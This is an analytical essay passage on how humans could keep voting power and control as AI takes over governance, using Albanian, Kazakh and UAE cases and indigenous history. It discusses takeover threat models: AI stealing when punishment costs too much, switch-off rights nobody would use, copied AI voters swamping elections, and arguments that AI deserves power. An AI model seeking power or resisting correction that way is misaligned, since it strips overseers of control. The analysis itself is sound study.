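Some people accept that humans may lose power but do not think this would be a disaster. People could become much richer, with less crime and better public services, even as their share of a much larger economy shrank. Kulveit and colleagues admit that marginal but lively human cultures would not obviously be bad in themselves. They still count the loss of influence as a great loss of potential, because people could no longer choose how most of the world's resources are used.

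A more radical view is that AI systems might deserve power more than humans do, because they could become wiser than people and might have interests that humans in charge would ignore. Supporters also point to moral progress. If people a thousand years ago had been able to lock in their values forever, the result would look terrible today, so people today should not lock in theirs either.

Duvenaud thinks the appeal to progress rests on an illusion. People measure the past by today's values, so the past seems to get steadily better as it approaches the present. Future values could differ from today's just as much, and the future would then look steadily worse by today's values. Wiblin replied that this assumes there are no moral facts for people to discover. If there are, later generations might know more about right and wrong, as they do about physics. Duvenaud answered that competition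 would select for the AI systems that grew fastest, whether or not they cared about those facts.

Duvenaud has a better argument for keeping control. If people stay in charge, they can still hand over the future if they become convinced that AI systems should inherit it, whereas if they lose control first, they have to hope that whatever replaces them is something they would have chosen. This is persuasive as long as people would be willing to hand over power. Wiblin objected that they might never agree to, and might go on mistreating AI systems that could suffer. Duvenaud doubts that competing AI systems would treat the weaker ones any better.

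Even someone who cares only about human comfort has reason to worry about losing power. Drago and Laine question whether any arrangement in which people have no power would last, however well it treated them at first. Duvenaud uses property taxes to show how such an arrangement might end. A family that owned its land outright could still have to give it up if a richer, faster-growing economy raised the land's value and the tax rose with it. Something like this happened to the Menominee after termination, when the company that held their land began selling plots to help pay its taxes.

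## What voting power humans could keep under AI decision-making

Several governments have given AI systems official titles or duties, and one state fund has given an AI system a vote, but so far people can overrule all of these systems. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, formerly a chatbot on the government's services website, as a minister for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree approving the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for the system. Albania's constitution allows only people to be ministers.

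Rama can therefore overrule Diella, though at first Diella decided little. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot" in October 2025 and later told DW that he saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Rama now wants Diella to supervise most stages of a tender, including the evaluation of bids. But work on the new system is only about to start, and people will still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

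It also matters which people keep control. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). An official who can alter the system may have more practical control over a contract than any voter.

Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board in October 2025, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reports that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial decisions. The human directors can outvote SKAI, but its vote would decide the matter if they split evenly. On a hypothetical board of six people and SKAI, the people would split three to three in 20 of 64 possible vote combinations.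 SKAI would be pivotal as often as any human director.

The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. In April 2026 its government said that within two years it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The country added an AI adviser to the cabinet in September, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026).

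An official quoted in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project, so he and the ministers under him can presumably stop or change a system. But the April announcement included no procedure for overruling or appealing a particular decision. The government will also assess ministers on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives them a reason not to intervene. Hereditary rulers choose the UAE's government, so the plan takes little power from voters there, but an elected government that copied it would risk taking more.

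On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. One of the compact's four guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact is only a proposal and may be hard to carry out. Britain's AI Security Institute has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore keep the legal right to overrule AI but be unable to do so.

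### Only humans vote, and AI systems carry out policy

The arrangement closest to these plans would keep elections as they are and hand the work of government to AI. Humans would cast every vote, and a small group that could decide a close election could still use that position to bargain with a party. The problem would come after the election, when the winners would have to rely on AI to turn their promises into payments, permits and inspections.

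Nunavut has a mild version of this problem, because outsiders hold about half of its government's jobs. But they are people who can resign, talk to a reporter or lose their jobs, and Inuit can train to replace them. If AI systems did the work much faster and better than humans, training people to replace them would not be realistic.

Voters' control would then depend on whether their representatives could find out what the systems had done. Suppose an AI system decides a million benefit claims a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Auditors who check 300 claims at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. If the system departs from the law only once in 100,000 decisions, checking 1,000 of them gives about a 1 per cent chance of finding an error. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread failures but likely to miss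 rare ones, even important ones such as a decision to keep a candidate off the ballot. They also work only if the auditors can recognise a wrong decision.

Finding a problem helps only if people can act on it without losing too much. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) models an AI system that cares nothing for people and can either trade with them or steal from them. If it steals, people can either accept the harm, *H*, or take the goods back and punish the system, at a cost of *C*. They will punish it only if *C* is less than *H*. The system trades if it expects punishment and steals otherwise.

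The same reasoning applies to a system that ignores the law. Switching off one faulty benefits system might delay payments for a few weeks. If the same AI also ran the hospitals and the power grid, *C* could be far greater than the harm from most broken promises. Parliament would keep the right to switch the AI off, but nobody would expect parliament to use that right.

Public opinion could also make it harder to keep humans in charge. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people would come to see putting a human in charge of anything important as irresponsible, much like letting a child perform surgery. He may be overstating this, since people accept much inefficiency from juries and elected amateurs. But a minister who overruled an AI system and was wrong would probably struggle to explain the decision.

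### Digital minds vote too, and humans have reserved seats or a veto

Some AI systems might develop interests of their own, and people might decide that these digital minds should vote. Humans could then keep a fixed number of reserved seats, or a veto over new laws. They would be guaranteed representation, but their share of the votes would shrink, so their influence would depend on how the digital voters divided.

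In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, 51 votes pass a bill. Humans hold 10 seats, and two digital parties hold 45 each. The table gives the humans' share of power on the Banzhaf index.

| Rule for the human seats | Digital parties may vote separately | Digital parties always vote together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | one third | none |
| Veto over every bill | three-fifths | one half |

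Reserved seats without a veto resemble New Zealand's Māori electorates, whose members have influenced who governs only when the other parties were almost evenly split. If the digital parties agreed on a bill, ten human members could not stop it.

A veto would be much stronger, but indigenous peoples have rarely had anything close to one over a national parliament. The nearest case is probably the New Zealand National Party's 2008 promise not to abolish the Māori seats without Māori consent, which covered one subject and had no legal force. The Menominee in the United States had no such promise, and Congress ended their federal recognition as a tribe against their will.

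Humans with a veto could also bargain, by approving a budget the digital parties wanted in return for a law humans wanted. But a veto only stops new laws, so it would not help people whose position was getting worse under existing ones, such as a family that could no longer pay the tax on its land.

### AI proxies vote as people would

AI proxies could vote on people's behalf by predicting what each person would choose. They would never miss an enrolment deadline, and they could vote on hundreds of bills that few people have time to read. This could help groups whose members vote less often. In New Zealand in 2023, for example, Māori made up a smaller share of those who voted than of those eligible, and giving every eligible person a proxy would have closed that gap.

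The predictions need not be very accurate if their errors are evenly spread. Suppose 52 per cent of people prefer option A and 48 per cent prefer B, and proxies get one person in ten wrong on each side. A's share is then

0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 48 = 51.6 per cent

and A still wins. But if the only error is that proxies record 5 per cent of A's supporters as preferring B, A's share falls to 49.4 per cent and B wins. A small error in one direction does more damage than a much larger error in both. Whoever trained the proxies could introduce such an error, deliberately or not, and it would be hard to spot in any one person's record.

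Letting people see and change their proxy's votes would help, although most would probably stop checking after a while. Groups would lose bargaining power even if every prediction were right. A party makes offers to a group because it is unsure how the group will vote. If the party could see the same predictions, it would know the smallest concession that would keep the group's support and have no reason to offer more.

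Other people have often claimed to speak for Indigenous peoples. The closest parallel to an AI proxy is guardianship, which Arizona cited to deny Indians the vote until 1948. In 1867, some North Island politicians wanted Europeans to fill the new Māori seats. An AI proxy might do better than a guardian because it would try to predict what people wanted instead of deciding what was good for them.

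But people can change their minds when they learn what a choice means. The Menominee first accepted termination when many of them thought they were voting for a payment, and later rejected it. A proxy trained on the first vote would have wrongly predicted that they would accept termination again.

### Humans decide between rival AI-backed powers

A small human vote could matter a great deal if two powers, each relying on AI, were so evenly matched that neither could win without human support. Humans could then seek offers from both. The Haudenosaunee held this position between the French and British empires in the early 1700s, and both empires sent gifts to keep their goodwill. Britain took Canada from France in 1760, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back gifts to Native nations because he no longer had a rival to outbid. The closest parliamentary case is from 2011, when the Māori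 Party's four votes passed the coastal law it had sought, although its only partner was National.

Thompson reaches a similar conclusion about people's output. If people can move to a rival superintelligent AI system, each system has a reason to take less from them, because driving them away would reduce what it could take later. People are worse off under a single AI system, but a patient one still leaves them enough to keep producing. Even a system with no long-term stake in people might have to pay them in advance, since they could refuse to produce more than they need to live on.

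All of this assumes that people produce something worth having. If AI could make everything more cheaply, the rival powers would have no economic reason to compete for people. People could bargain with their votes instead of their output, but only if both powers had agreed to accept election results, and a power that expected to lose might prefer to ignore them.

Humans would also have to vote as a bloc, which humanity as a whole has never done, and be willing to support either side. If one side were openly hostile to them, the other could take their support for granted, as Labour could with its Māori members after 1946.

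### The copying problem

Giving digital minds the vote raises a problem no human electorate has had, because digital minds can be copied. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that software can reproduce as fast as someone can supply the hardware. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen well within one person's life.

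Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and 100,000 AI voters, and the number of AI voters doubles every year. After seven years, there would be 12.8 million AI voters, outnumbering the humans for the first time.

| Year | AI voters | Human share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 92.6% |
| 6 | 6.4 million | 61.0% |
| 7 | 12.8 million | 43.9% |
| 10 | 102.4 million | 8.9% |
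| 14 | 1.6 billion | 0.6% |

Starting with fewer AI voters would not preserve the human majority for much longer. If there were only 10,000 at first, humans would keep it for three more years.

AI voters could decide elections well before they were a majority, especially if copies of the same system all voted the same way. In year 3 there are 800,000 AI voters. If humans preferred one candidate by 53 per cent to 47, that candidate would lead by 600,000 votes, and the AI voters could reverse the result by all backing the other candidate.

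The settler population in New Zealand grew more slowly than this. It doubled roughly every four years between 1840 and 1858, which was fast enough to outnumber Māori within a generation.

The simplest way for humans to keep their voting power is not to let AI systems vote. That would be easy to defend if AI systems had no interests, but if they did, humans would be repeating what settler governments did when they kept finding reasons to say indigenous people were not ready to vote.

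All copies of one system could also share a single vote. But copies with different experiences may come to want different things, and a developer could make slightly different versions to get more votes. Someone would have to decide when a copy had become a separate voter, and that decision could settle elections, much as the legal definition of Māori affects the number of Māori seats.

Governments could also limit copying. Bostrom and Shulman argue in a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that rights such as the freedom to reproduce would have to be adapted for AI systems with superhuman abilities in those areas. This seems right, since if copying were unlimited and every copy had an equal vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election. Limits would be hard to enforce, though, because a country that allowed more copying might gain a larger workforce.

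### Why a fixed human share would come under pressure

Humans could let digital minds vote and still guarantee themselves half the seats, however many AI voters there were. In the example, one human vote would then count as much as 1.3 AI votes in year 7, 10 AI votes in year 10 and 164 in year 14.

New Zealand's Māori electorates have roughly the same average population as general ones, yet several parties want to abolish them in the name of equality. The same argument would be much stronger against a fixed human share, and would get stronger every year. Duvenaud expects critics to call such privileges "speciesist". He told 80,000 Hours that they might also object that the resources supporting one "legacy human" could run perhaps millions of digital minds.

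How well the guarantee protected humans would depend heavily on the majority needed to repeal it. If humans held 50 of 100 seats and a simple majority could repeal the guarantee, as it can the Māori seats, a united digital bloc would need only one human member to change sides. If repeal took three-quarters of all members, 26 united human members could prevent it. But the three-quarters rule would itself need entrenching, and New Zealand has not entrenched its own three-quarters rule.

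A smaller share of voting power might last longer because the digital minds would give up less. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about wealth. They consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that could benefit enormously from them, and 0.01 per cent to humans. The digital minds would do almost as well as if they had everything, and humans could still be very rich if the economy had grown enough.

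Keeping a small share works much better for wealth than for votes. A ten-thousandth of a vast economy might support all humans comfortably, but the same share of votes would hardly ever decide anything. The smaller the human share, the more willing digital minds would be to leave it alone, but the less say it would give humans.

### Advantages that indigenous peoples did not have

Indigenous peoples in the United States, Canada and Australia had to win the vote from legislatures and courts that others controlled. Humans start with every vote and write the rules, so they can decide whether AI systems will ever vote and entrench that decision while nobody else has a say. In this respect humans are more like the settlers in New Zealand, who decided how many seats Māori would have in parliament.

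Starting in control does not guarantee keeping it. Native Hawaiians had their own kingdom and lost it. But they faced people who already had weapons and wanted power, whereas humans still have time to decide what AI systems can do before relying on them.

Humans also shape the AI systems themselves, whereas no indigenous people could choose what settlers wanted. Developers can train AI to accept correction and respect election results, and this could be humanity's greatest advantage if the training works. However, a few companies do most of this training, and they may not give AI the instructions that voters would.

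AI systems may also have no interests that compete with human ones. Settlers and Māori competed for the same land, but an AI system might want nothing for itself, and many systems with different tasks might have no more in common than the people who use them. In that case there would be little reason to give them votes, and most of the copying problem would disappear.

If such systems did get votes, ordinary voters would lose power to the systems' owners, not to AI. A company that could make 12.8 million AI voters who agreed with it would outvote 10 million people, even if the AI systems had no ambitions of their own.

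### Where humans would be worse off

Indigenous populations recovered, and some of their political influence came with that recovery. But the Māori census count has doubled only about once every 28 years since 1896, even with a wider definition of who is Māori. If the 10 million human voters in the example grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be only 10.7 million in year 7, against 12.8 million AI voters. Widening the definition of a voter could not help either, because nearly every adult would already be one.

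AI systems could also act faster than voters can respond through elections. The UAE plans for AI to evaluate results and make improvements "in real time", while most voters can change their government only every few years. Indigenous leaders often had years to fight a bad policy before it had done all its damage. The Menominee won back their recognition 12 years after termination took effect and still had most of their forest. An automated government might make changes within a few months that a later government could not undo.

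The most serious weakness is that a vote, like a court ruling, is worth little if nobody has to obey the result. In *Worcester v. Georgia* in 1832, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia went on giving away Cherokee land by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it. In 1838 federal troops began forcing most of the Cherokee to move west, and thousands died.

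Later rulings for indigenous people had more effect because officials carried them out. Arizona's registrars had to register Native Americans to vote after 1948, and state officials did not want to defy their own supreme court. Automated police and soldiers might not refuse orders from a government that had lost an election, so building them to obey only the winner would protect human voters better than a reserved share of seats. This would have to be done before such a government controlled them, and voters would need a way to check that it had been done.
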